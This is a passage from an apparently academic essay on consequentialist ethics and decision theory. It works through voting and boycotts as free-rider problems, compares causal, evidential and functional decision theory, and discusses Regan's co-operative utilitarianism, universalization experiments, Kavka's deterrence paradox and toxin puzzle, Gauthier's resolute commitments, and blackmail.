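| Average | 100 | 101 |

Ridge's method selects code B, which is far worse than code A unless everybody accepts it. Ridge could leave out levels of acceptance that no society will reach, but a single extreme value could still decide the result. Hooker and Fletcher also argue that choosing 90 percent does little harm if the resulting rules are sensible. They argue too that general rules about doing good and preventing disaster adapt to societies where few people behave well.

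The choice of level matters more for confidentiality than for most rules. If 90 percent of therapists keep secrets and patients can't tell which ones do, a patient who talks has a 10 percent chance of exposure and may decide to risk it. If only 40 percent keep secrets, he has a 60 percent chance of exposure and will probably say nothing, so one more discreet therapist hardly changes what patients expect. A code designed for the first situation could require a therapist in the second to let someone die to protect trust that patients don't have. Hooker and Fletcher could say that the disaster rule should then require her to warn, but this makes the best rule depend on how many therapists actually keep secrets. Greene and Levinstein would replace the imagined 90 percent with a decision theory that counts only people whose choices are actually linked to hers.

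## A vote or a boycott that changes nothing by itself

Unlike a therapist's warning, which may by itself save a victim's life, one vote in a large election almost certainly changes nothing. Greene and Levinstein built the theory in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* around this problem. Their example is Molly, who thinks that Stephen would do more good as president than Leopold. Getting to the polls is a nuisance, and if she stays home, she has a free afternoon and the result is almost certainly the same. But if enough of Stephen's supporters stay home for the same reason, he loses.

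A free rider benefits from others' cooperation without contributing, because their contribution would make no difference. Molly isn't selfish, which makes her case awkward for consequentialists. Her free afternoon is a small good, and if her vote achieves nothing, there is no other good to weigh against it.

Jimmy is in a shop, deciding whether to buy a can of DB Cola. Its maker, LexCorp, runs a mine that exposes local people to dangerous chemicals. LexCorp would stop mining only if a boycott made the mine unprofitable, and it is very unlikely that enough people will join one. Jimmy enjoys the cola, and not buying one can won't close the mine.

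### When a tiny chance is enough

The standard reply is that Molly's vote might decide the election. That would affect everyone in the country, so even a tiny chance of it may justify spending an afternoon voting. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) cites an estimate by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan that a voter in a closely contested American state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Suppose Stephen's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in all, and that voting costs Molly $50 in lost time. Her vote is then worth $3,000 on average. With these figures, a follower of CDT who cares about everyone equally should vote whenever her chance of changing the result is above 1 in 600 million.

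The reply fails if Molly lives in a state that one candidate is sure to win. In 2020, *The Economist* forecast that Joe Biden would get between 56 and 64 percent of the vote in New Jersey. Suppose Stephen has the same forecast, and it follows a bell curve centred on 60 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the result falls in that range. If 4.5 million people vote, Molly's chance of changing the winner is about 1 in 120 billion, and her vote is worth about 25 cents. Forecasts go wrong more often than a bell curve implies, so her true chance may be higher, but it would have to be 200 times as high to justify the trip.

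Similar reasoning often works for consumers. If a shop orders cola in crates of 24, a customer who gives up one can has about a 1 in 24 chance of making it order one crate fewer, so on average she reduces orders by one can. Greene and Levinstein designed Jimmy's case to block this reply. The mine makes people ill just by being there, however much LexCorp digs up, so selling slightly less cola helps nobody. Jimmy's refusal helps only if it is the one that closes the mine.

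Molly might claim a share of the credit for Stephen's victory even if he would have won without her. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows why a consequentialist shouldn't count credit this way. Suppose that 100 people can each either join a project, which succeeds if at least 60 of them join, or produce 1 unit of good on their own:

| | Others who have joined | Value of success | Jones's share if he joins | What his joining really adds |
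|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 99 | 110 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Project B | 59 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |

If Jones compares his share with the 1 unit he could produce alone, he joins project A, which would succeed without him, and abandons project B, which would fail without him. Counting shares would therefore lead people to vote when their votes can't change the result and to stay home when they could.

### Twins who choose alone

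Greene and Levinstein introduce their alternative with the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, one of whom they call Aomame. Each twin cares only about her own money.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | $5 each | Aomame $0, twin $10 |
| Aomame defects | Aomame $10, twin $0 | $1 each |

CDT recommends defecting, which pays Aomame more whatever her twin does. EDT recommends cooperating if the chance that they choose alike is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. At 90 percent, cooperating is worth $4.50 and defecting $1.90. At 60 percent, cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $4.60.

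FDT also recommends cooperating with a near-perfect twin. With other partners, a single figure for similarity can mislead, because what matters is how much the partner's choice would differ if one's own did. Greene and Levinstein describe Randolf, who follows CDT or FDT at random. Suppose he defects whenever he follows CDT and chooses as Aomame does whenever he follows FDT. If r is the chance that he follows FDT, cooperating is worth $5r to her and defecting is worth $1. She should cooperate if r is above 1/5, far below 5/7. The threshold is lower here because Randolf never cooperates when she defects, so she has no chance of getting the $10.

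The twins' dilemma depends on their selfishness. An impartial consequentialist would add up the two payoffs, which come to $10 if either twin cooperates and $2 if neither does, so she would have no reason to defect even if she followed CDT. Impartiality doesn't resolve Molly's case, because she already counts everyone's welfare and her trip to the polls still seems a waste.

### Judging an act wherever the same reasoning occurs

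Generalized act consequentialism differs from ordinary act consequentialism only in using FDT instead of CDT. Molly still judges one act, her own vote, and doesn't ask which rule society should teach. She asks what would happen if her way of deciding led her, and everyone who decides similarly, to vote.

Jimmy reasons in the same way. If his way of deciding led him to buy the cola, similar shoppers would keep buying from companies like LexCorp, which would keep making people ill. If it led him to refuse, they would refuse too, and a boycott would have a high enough chance of success to outweigh the pleasure he'd lose, so he doesn't buy it. Greene and Levinstein accept that he may buy it if very few people are like him, because even together their refusals wouldn't close the mine.

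The theory requires Molly to count the costs to everyone whose decision is linked to hers as well as the benefits. In the New Jersey example, suppose that the state's result will settle the whole election. The figures then depend on how many of Stephen's supporters would stay home if she did:

| Linked supporters, including Molly | Cost of their trips | Expected gain from their votes | Better choice |
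|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 25 cents | Stay home |
| 100,000 | $5 million | About $120,000 | Stay home |
| 500,000 | $25 million | About $390 million | Vote |

The break-even point is about 310,000 people, or one in nine of the supporters Stephen expects to turn out. With fewer than that, Stephen is so far ahead that their votes are wasted even when counted together. In a close race, the link hardly matters, because a thousand linked votes take about a thousand times as much effort as one and are about a thousand times as likely to change the result. CDT and generalized act consequentialism therefore agree. They disagree when a large group of votes would be useful but a single vote is almost useless.

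Greene and Levinstein think their theory, generalized act consequentialism, adapts to circumstances better than rule consequentialism. Suppose a beach gets so few visitors that each can safely take home a pretty pebble. Parents teach their children that this is fine, and two generations later large crowds strip the beach. A more detailed rule might have prevented this, but detailed rules are harder to teach. Someone who follows Greene and Levinstein's theory uses what she now knows about the crowds, and her reasoning doesn't have to be easy to teach.

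### Why Greene and Levinstein reject EDT

EDT also gives Molly a reason to vote, since her vote is evidence that similar people will vote. Greene and Levinstein object that EDT counts too many kinds of evidence. Suppose Molly believes that Stephen will probably win only if a severe depression is already coming, and that its harm would far outweigh any good either candidate could do. Her vote is then evidence that Stephen's supporters are turning out, that he will win, and therefore that a depression is coming.

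As an illustration, suppose the depression is worth −100 and Stephen's victory +10, and he wins only if the depression is coming and his supporters vote. If Molly votes, the chance of a depression is 60 percent; if she stays home, it is 40 percent. Under EDT, voting is worth 0.6 × (−90), or −54, and staying home is worth 0.4 × (−100), or −40, so EDT recommends staying home. Neither Molly's vote nor the reasoning she shares with Stephen's other supporters affects the economy, so FDT uses the same chance of a depression for both options. If that chance is 50 percent, voting is worth −45 and staying home is worth −50, so FDT recommends voting.

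A defender of EDT can reply that Molly probably knows why she feels like voting. If worrying economic news has made her keener on Stephen, she already has the evidence about the depression, and her vote adds no further evidence. This reply, which some defenders of EDT also give in the disease case, works only if she knows her own motives well.

Greene and Levinstein's other objection is that EDT stops recommending cooperation once an agent knows what others will do. If Molly is certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote, she learns nothing new from her own vote, and EDT recommends staying home. They point out that people who ask "what if everyone did that?" want to do their part even then, or especially then. This describes such people well, but a consequentialist may wonder whether they are right. If Stephen is certain to win, voting takes Molly an afternoon and changes nothing. FDT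 can recommend it only by treating a result she already knows as if it still depended on her reasoning, as it does when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Schwarz's objection to leaving the visible $1,000 therefore applies to her vote as well.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* defends EDT for voting without discussing generalized act consequentialism. Its main argument is about voters in safe states. A New Jersey voter who supports the candidate Stephen resembles many of his supporters in close states, so her vote is evidence that they will turn out too. One objection is that polls already give her more information than her own vote could. The paper replies that polls leave the close states uncertain and may also show how similar other voters are to her.

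Another objection is that whatever draws Stephen's supporters to the polls may also draw out Leopold's. If it brings out equal numbers of each, Molly's vote is no evidence that Stephen will win. The paper says the two effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly. This is true, but even partial cancellation could remove most of the benefit. The paper also accepts a strange consequence. If an undecided voter finds that he has always voted for the loser, EDT can recommend that he vote for the worse candidate, because his doing so is evidence that the better one will win. FDT avoids this result unless his reasoning and other people's are linked in some very odd way.

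### Who counts as similar?

Greene and Levinstein adjust the required similarity with a parameter called sim, which determines how far other people's decisions vary with the agent's. Its settings range from counting only exact copies of the agent's decision procedure to counting every decision procedure in the world to some extent. Molly can use a setting that includes only Stephen's supporters or one that includes all potential voters.

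Greene and Levinstein regard this freedom as an advantage. When people ask "what if everyone did that?", they hardly ever mean literally everyone, and different people mean different groups. A theorist can set sim to generalize only as far as fits our moral convictions. Greene and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to tell which procedures are linked, but say that CDT has unsettled technical details too.

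But if theorists can adjust sim until it gives the verdict they want, the theory doesn't independently support that verdict. Greene and Levinstein criticised rule consequentialists for choosing an arbitrary level of acceptance, such as 90 percent, and sim seems open to the same complaint. The choice of sim also matters more than the disputes about CDT, because those mostly concern unusual cases, while sim determines whether Molly should vote in an ordinary election.

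Much depends on whether Molly counts Leopold's supporters among the people whose reasoning is linked to hers, since many of them are also wondering whether one vote is worth the trip. Suppose the linked group includes 500,000 of Stephen's supporters and 450,000 of Leopold's. If they all vote, Stephen gains a net of only 50,000 votes, while the trips cost $47.5 million. In the New Jersey example, the theory would then recommend staying home. Molly can exclude Leopold's supporters because they want a different result, but they may reason about voting exactly as she does. Some of Stephen's supporters, by contrast, may vote out of habit without considering whether one vote matters.

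It would be better to treat similarity as a question of fact. In the desert case, choosing a convenient parameter doesn't make the driver a better judge of character. If his forecast doesn't track how the hitchhiker reasons, the forecast gives her no reason to pay. Likewise, if other shoppers would make the same choices whatever Jimmy decided, he helps nobody by leaving the can on the shelf and going without the drink. Setting sim so that he refuses anyway assumes a boycott that won't happen.

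The real link between voters' choices would be difficult to measure. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* points to strong correlations between the votes of people from the same demographic groups. These correlations are relevant to EDT, but FDT requires shared reasoning. Two neighbours may both stay home because it is raining, or both vote because their parents always did. Their choices match, but neither choice depends on how the other neighbour reasons about free riding.

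### When only a third of people can safely do it

Molly and Jimmy both do what they would want every linked person to do, but sometimes the best result requires similar people to act differently. Greene and Levinstein give the example of Umberto, who is deciding whether to have children. He thinks about half the population is similar enough to him that their decisions depend on his, and that the other half will have one child each on average. If more than a third of the similar half have children, there will be an environmental catastrophe.

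The theory can't recommend that all these people have children, and recommending that none of them do would needlessly deprive many of families they want. One solution is to recommend children only to the third who want them most. In a country of 60 million adults, the decisions of 30 million are linked to Umberto's, and up to 10 million of those people can safely have children. Umberto should have children if he is in the top third, and otherwise not.

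This answer fits the version of FDT in which an agent chooses a policy, with different acts for different situations. The answer also requires people to know how strongly they want children compared with everyone else. If 40 percent of them believe they are in the top third, 12 million have children and the catastrophe happens. A cautious theorist would therefore set a stricter limit, such as the top quarter, or use a sign of desire that is harder to misjudge.

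The same flexibility weakens the case for voting in a safe state. If Stephen's supporters can follow different policies in different states, they could vote wherever the race is close and stay home in New Jersey, as long as enough still vote there. Molly's resemblance to voters in close states is then a reason for them to vote, but not for her. EDT can still recommend that she vote if her choice is evidence of theirs. Under FDT, that evidence doesn't matter if the same reasoning leads to different acts in close states and in New Jersey.

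### Finding people who are willing to cooperate

Regan took a different route to the same goal, four decades earlier. He wanted a theory that would be good for one person to follow alone and also good for a group to follow together, and he showed with a two-person example that act utilitarianism isn't both. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
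|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

The numbers measure the total good, and both men want as much of it as possible. If both push, each has done the best he could, given what the other did. But the same is true if neither pushes, since either of them would have reduced the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone. Two perfect act utilitarians can therefore end up with 6 when they could have had 10. When Whiff is unsure what Poof will do, he should push if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 3/8. The same threshold applies to Poof, so if both think the chance is lower, neither pushes.

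Regan's answer, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each person to follow five steps:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint plan with anyone else who is willing.
2. Work out who else is willing, understands the situation and has correctly identified the other co-operators.
3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond.
4. Identify the best plan for the co-operators, given how everyone else behaves.
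5. Do your own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps successfully, they recognise each other as cooperators and push. If Poof isn't willing to cooperate and won't push, Whiff finds this out and doesn't push either. Regan calls a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

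He also proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only prescribes acts. In the button case, if Poof doesn't push and Whiff alone is following the theory, it must require Whiff not to push, because pushing would get him 0 instead of 6. For the same reason, it must require Poof not to push when Whiff doesn't. So when neither pushes, both have done what the theory requires, but they get 6 instead of 10. Co-operative utilitarianism avoids this by also requiring people to look for partners.

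The proof seems to cover generalized act consequentialism, which also judges only acts. If Whiff and Poof wrongly think they reason differently, and each expects the other not to push, both can follow the theory and end up with 6. If Whiff wrongly thinks Poof reasons as he does, he may push alone and get 0. Greene and Levinstein could fairly answer that a theory of expected value can't guarantee good results for people with false beliefs. But people who follow Regan's second step at least know which facts to look for. Those facts are about willingness and mutual understanding, so two co-operators needn't think alike in other ways.

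Molly can't check the attitudes of millions of voters, and Regan accepts that in practice she has to rely on a rough estimate. If she estimates that hardly anyone else is looking for partners, his theory has the same implications for her as act utilitarianism. Jimmy would probably make a similar estimate about other shoppers, in which case both theories permit him to buy the cola.

Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, considers when to treat other people's choices as fixed. Suppose you are driving behind a slow truck and need to overtake it to keep your job. Accelerating is disastrous unless you also change lanes. It would be silly to decide whether to accelerate by predicting that your hands will steer straight ahead, since you control both your hands and your foot. Another person's choice is often more like the path of a hurricane, which you can only predict.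 Portmore argues for a position between these extremes, on which whether to rely on somebody else's cooperation depends on whether you can ensure it, for example by having the right attitudes yourself. Molly has no such control over Stephen's other supporters, so anyone who wants her to treat their votes as open needs a different kind of link between her choice and theirs.

The economist John Harsanyi made the case for rule utilitarianism with a voting example in 1977. A thousand people favour a very good measure, which passes only if they all vote. Voting is slightly inconvenient, and they can't communicate. An act utilitarian votes only if he is reasonably sure that the other 999 will, so a little doubt can defeat the measure. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians choose the strategy that would do the most good if they all followed it, so they all vote and the measure passes.

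Because the measure needs everyone's vote, each vote is decisive if the others turn up. This makes it a problem of trust, like Whiff and Poof's, rather than of free riding. If the measure needed only 800 votes, it could pass even if some voters stayed home. Rule utilitarians could then each vote with a probability of 84 percent. About 840 would turn up, saving about 160 trips, and the chance of fewer than 800 votes would be well under 1 in 1,000. Like Umberto's policy, this lets people who reason alike do different things.

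Harsanyi's theory is closer to generalized act consequentialism than to Hooker's theory, because it links actual people who share a commitment and takes everybody else's behaviour as given. It also settles who counts as similar, since only fellow rule utilitarians do. But if one of them decided to stay home, the others wouldn't automatically do the same. Harsanyi assumes that they have committed to a common strategy, and a follower of CDT will ask why she should keep to it once everybody else has voted.

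### How people reason about their own vote

In 1984, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. They asked students to imagine supporting one of two parties in a fictional country, where millions supported each party and millions more supported neither. Some students read that turnout among the parties' supporters would decide the election, while others read that the unaligned voters would. In both versions the winning margin would be hundreds of thousands of votes, so one vote had no realistic chance of changing the result.

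Students were more willing to vote if they had read that the supporters would decide the election. They also considered their own choice stronger evidence of what other supporters would do. CDT gives no reason for this difference, since one vote was equally useless in both versions. EDT does, and so does FDT if the supporters reason alike. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of those two theories describes the students better. A student who believed that her vote would somehow cause others to turn out would also have behaved the same way.

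Other research supports the idea that people use their own choices as evidence of what others will choose. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites a 1985 review of 115 tests, which found that people tend to think a choice is more common if they have made it themselves. This is partly bias, because people mix with others like them and want others to agree. But people also judge a group's behaviour more accurately after considering what they would do themselves, so their own choices do provide some evidence.

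In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied people's moral judgments about acts that are harmless unless many people do them. In their main example, 20 people are fishing in a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. One of the 20, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want to catch more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish.

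John does no harm in either version, yet 76 percent of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when the others weren't interested, and only 44 percent did when they were. Levine and colleagues conclude that some people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

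The participants might instead have thought that John was breaking a local norm, since all his neighbours had refused the hook. To test this, the researchers told a new group that all 20 people would like to use the hook, but that everyone except John was personally committed to traditional fishing. When the lake could support only five users, 51 percent found John's act acceptable, compared with 93 percent when it could support any number. The neighbours' refusal was the same in both versions, so a norm can't explain the difference.

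In a further experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil. If everyone on the lake used it, the fish would die, which would harm the fishermen but not John. When the fishermen wanted the oil too, 42 percent of participants found his act acceptable, compared with 71 percent when the fishermen didn't want it. Because the loss of the fish wouldn't harm John, participants must have been considering more than whether his plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it.

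Many people don't reason this way. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 percent found John's act acceptable every time and 18 percent never did. The other 27 percent changed their answers, mostly at the point where the number of interested people was large enough to harm the fish. The researchers report similar reasoning in children. A later review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, treats these results as evidence that people sometimes judge an act by asking what everyone affected could agree to.

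These judgments fit generalized act consequentialism less well than they seem to. Participants knew that nobody else would use the hook, whatever John did. Unless sim links him to neighbours who have already decided differently, his choice has no bearing on theirs, so the theory lets him use the hook. People who condemned him were asking what would happen if everyone felt free to use it, which is closer to the question rule consequentialists ask. This matters because Greene and Levinstein recommend their theory partly for matching how people who generalize actually think.

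### Free riding as unfairness

In *What If Everyone Did That?*, Salomon (2025) offers an explanation that needs neither a link between choices nor a special decision theory. When people ask "what if everyone did that?", they are objecting that someone is making an exception of himself. John's neighbours want more fish too, but they hold back to protect the lake. John relies on their restraint when he uses the hook, and he treats his own wishes as more important than theirs. If they didn't want more fish, he would not be taking something they had given up.

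An act consequentialist can include this unfairness among the bad results of the act, just as some consequentialists count a killing as bad in itself. Molly should then vote if the unfairness of relying on other voters is worse than losing an afternoon, even if she follows CDT. Like Schwarz's proposal about promises, this changes what the agent values instead of how she decides. It also allows exceptions. Salomon considers a fisherman who could use a large trawler to earn money for his whole community while everyone else keeps to small nets. His using it would be unfair, but the benefits might outweigh the unfairness.

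The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued that the question is a poor test of fairness. If every farmer became a dentist, there would be a famine, yet a farmer called Dalrymple does nothing unfair by retraining. Salomon answers that whether she acts unfairly depends on what the other farmers want. If most of them enjoy farming, they lose nothing when she leaves. But if they all want to leave and stay only to keep the community fed, they can fairly ask why she should be the one to go. Anyone applying the test should therefore describe her act in a way that would appeal to most of the others, such as "pursuing her dreams" instead of "becoming a dentist".

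This explains the experiments on fishing better than FDT does, and it gives Molly a reason to vote that doesn't depend on how many people think like her. But a consequentialist has to accept that unfairness is bad even when it makes nobody worse off in any other way, and some will see no reason to. The explanation also doesn't give Jimmy a reason to join the boycott. Salomon says that someone who drives a polluting car isn't making an exception of himself if nobody else has started to cut emissions, because he isn't relying on anyone's sacrifice. If hardly anyone is boycotting LexCorp, Jimmy isn't relying on anyone's sacrifice either. Unless other shoppers' decisions are linked to his, neither fairness nor FDT gives him a reason not to buy the can.

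## A threat that would be wrong to carry out

A policy of deterrence can require an agent to do harm, whereas Molly's policy takes up an afternoon and the secret surgeon's requires leaving the young man alone. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders have to mean the threat, because their rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to wipe out the human race. Kavka thought the reasons against retaliating were conclusive, even though it would punish the attackers and stop them from dominating the postwar world.

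### Intending what one should not do

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack is 10 percent without a threat and 1 percent with a sincere one. An attack does 100 units of harm, and retaliation adds 500.

| | Chance of attack | Total harm if it comes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Sincere threat | 1% | 600 | 6 |

Making the threat is the better choice, since it cuts the expected harm from 10 to 6. But once an attack has come, the threat has already failed, and the leaders would only raise the total harm from 100 to 600 by retaliating.

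A threat this destructive has to work very well to be worth making. If it left the chance of attack at 2 percent, because the rival doubted it or might attack by mistake, the expected harm would be 12, and making no threat would be better. Kavka considered only cases where the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. If retaliation added 100 units instead of 500, the threat would bring the expected harm down to 2. The case for making the threat would be much stronger, but carrying out the threat would still achieve nothing.

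Kavka's argument doesn't depend on accepting utilitarianism as a whole. He assumes that people should do the most useful act when enormous harm is at stake, others will probably suffer serious injustice if they don't, and the act carries at most a small risk that they will do something inherently evil. Even someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong could accept this, because forming the intention kills nobody and will probably never lead to a killing.

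The conclusion conflicts with the principle that it is wrong to intend an act one knows would be wrong, which few moralists have questioned. A man who plans a murder seems as bad as a murderer if he fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first. Anthony Kenny used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka replied that we usually judge an intention by the act it leads to because it has no other important effects. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. The person who forms it need not want to retaliate.

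A good person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. If she is moral, she accepts that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and if she is also rational, she can't intend to act against them. Someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives wouldn't have this difficulty. Kavka concluded that a good person might have to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that made her vengeful enough to mean the threat. Regan suggested to him a more direct case, in which a villain will kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself.

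Kavka compares three good people who could each prevent a disaster by becoming worse. One refuses, one succeeds, and one sincerely tries but fails. He suspects that we admire the third most, despite her failure. He also concludes that it could be wrong for leaders who are already vengeful to reform.

### The toxin puzzle

Nuclear war raises so many other moral questions that the difficulty about intentions is hard to isolate. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives a much simpler example. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. The contract forbids tricks such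 as hypnosis, and also outside incentives such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

You would gladly be ill for a day for $1,000,000, but the billionaire is paying you to intend to drink, whether or not you do. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and you can't intend to do something that you expect not to do. Planning to form the intention now and drop it in the morning doesn't help, because anyone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. Most people couldn't believe that the earth is flat, for example, even for a large reward.

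The puzzle resembles the hitchhiker's, but lacks the moral reasons that make her case hard to judge. The billionaire loses nothing if you pour the toxin down the sink, and his contract explicitly allows you to change your mind. Any reason to drink must come from the connection between tonight's intention and tomorrow's choice.

FDT gives you a reason to drink the toxin only if your intention tonight depends on how you will reason tomorrow. The two are linked for someone who knows herself well. If her reasoning tomorrow would lead her to leave the toxin, she will realise this tonight and lose the money, so a follower of FDT drinks. Someone who is bad at predicting her own choices might sincerely intend to drink even if she would decide against it in the afternoon. She would get the million whether or not she drank, so even FDT would give her no reason to make herself ill.

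### Does a good plan justify the act?

David Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers keep agreements they could profitably break, thinks you should drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He argues that we should judge a way of making decisions by how well our lives go if we use it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it selects. People who can commit themselves to drinking get $1,000,000 and a day's illness, while people who decide everything by its future consequences get neither.

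Gauthier supports this by comparing the plan with a mechanical guarantee. Suppose the billionaire would pay you to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think the money well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier asks why it should be irrational to get the same million more comfortably, by making up your mind to drink and then doing so. Kavka could answer that the straps remove your choice, whereas if you have only made up your mind, you still have to choose to be ill for nothing.

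Gauthier doesn't think people should honour every commitment. He says you should keep one if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because without the commitment you would not have the million. Keeping a careless promise to meet someone fails it if you need the time to prepare for an important interview.

Most threats fail this test too, which forced Gauthier to change his mind. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarises his earlier view that if it is rational to intend an act, it is rational to perform it. On that view, leaders who rightly threatened to retaliate should do so if their threat failed. By 1994 Gauthier had seen a difference between promises and threats. If I promise to help with your harvest in return for your help with mine, I have to keep the promise only after you have helped me, whereas I have to carry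 out a threat only after it has failed. In the nuclear example, leaders who retaliate bring the total harm to 600, but it would have been at most 100 if they had never made the threat.

Gauthier still allows some retaliation as part of a wider policy. Suppose a firm has 20 competitors, each of which would cost it $1 million by cutting prices. If the firm has a policy of retaliating, only two of them cut prices, but each retaliation costs the firm another $3 million. The policy costs it $8 million in all, compared with $20 million if it never made threats. The firm is better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so on Gauthier's view it should retaliate. But a single retaliation costing $50 million would lose the firm more than the policy had saved. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it, and he thinks a rational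 agent could neither sincerely make such a threat nor carry it out.

A critic can still object that the firm would save $3 million by ignoring one price cut, if no other competitor would find out. Gauthier answers that a firm that meant to do this would not really have the policy. That is true, but it concerns what the firm intended at the start, and the critic is asking what the firm should do now.

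Edward McClennen defended a similar idea called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if she would otherwise prefer something else when the time comes. According to Piper's account in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thought that the later self has an incentive to respect the earlier self's resolve when being resolute gives the best outcome. This argument has some force in the toxin case, since the person who has to drink the toxin also has the million, but much less after a nuclear attack, since the leaders have gained nothing from their resolve.

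Philosophers more readily accept resoluteness when it protects people from temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who gets $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current running through his body. He can't feel any single increase, but if he always takes the money, he will end up in agony. Philosophers widely agree that he should stop at some point, but not that anyone should drink the toxin. The difference seems reasonable, because the man will bitterly regret it if he never stops, while someone who takes the million and doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret.

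David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He thought that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow were two acts, and that one could be right and the other wrong without contradiction. He considered the reply that nobody can give herself an intention without also giving herself a desire to fulfil it, which would make fulfilling it rational. Lewis answered that retaliating would then satisfy that one desire at the expense of all her others. He likewise saw no need for a single verdict on the people in the missile fields. If the paradox applied to them, they would be benefactors of their country who were also ready to commit massacres. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his country actually practised.

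Kavka and Lewis have the better case about what to do after a threat has failed, and Gauthier largely came to agree. But FDT favours retaliating on the figures above. If the rival's forecast depends on how the leaders would reason after an attack, the expected harm is 6 under a policy of retaliating and 10 under a policy of holding back. The reasoning that leads a follower of FDT to pay the driver would also lead her to kill millions of people after the threat had failed. In the earlier cases, reasoning about policies at least led to acts that most people admire.

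Gauthier's test lets us accept one result without the other. Under it, the hitchhiker should pay, since she is better off than if she had made no promise, and the leaders should not carry out their threat. But leaders known to follow the test cannot make a credible threat of this kind, so they face an expected harm of 10 instead of 6. Christiano decides most things as if others could foresee them, but he too makes an exception here, writing in *Integrity for consequentialists* that he would not bomb Moscow over an invasion of Latvia on the theory that being vindictive guarantees peace.

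### Refusing to be blackmailed

People can also use policies to resist threats. *Dynamic Choice* retells an example of Parfit's, based on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders Moe to open his safe and threatens to shoot Moe's children if he refuses. Moe expects the robber to kill them all anyway, to stop them describing his car to the police. So Moe swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a while, and staggers around the room inviting the robber to shoot the children he loves. Threats no longer work on Moe, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

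Moe needed the drug because he would have given in without it. FDT is supposed to let a person refuse while still thinking clearly. Schwarz discusses the case of Donald, who has a secret, and Stormy, who wants money to keep it. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes Stormy as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too, and both suffer. Paying is better for him. Stormy will blackmail him if she expects him to see this, but will leave him alone if she expects him to refuse, so a follower of FDT refuses.

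Schwarz thinks refusing to pay is insane if the blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 and exposure would ruin you. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he stipulates that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else. He objects that you can't choose not to have been blackmailed, which is the same objection he makes in the case of the visible $1,000.

The disagreement depends on the size of the demand and on how well the blackmailer predicts. Suppose she threatens only people she expects to pay, she is right 99 percent of the time about both payers and refusers, and ruin counts as a loss of $1,000,000.

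| Demand | Average loss for someone who would pay | Average loss for someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.99 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $990 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $99,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy only when the demand is above about $10,100. When the demand is $1, refusing is better only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, but with an ordinary one FDT would also recommend paying the dollar. The dispute is more realistic when the demand is $100,000. Once threatened, a follower of CDT pays, while a follower of FDT refuses and loses ten times as much.

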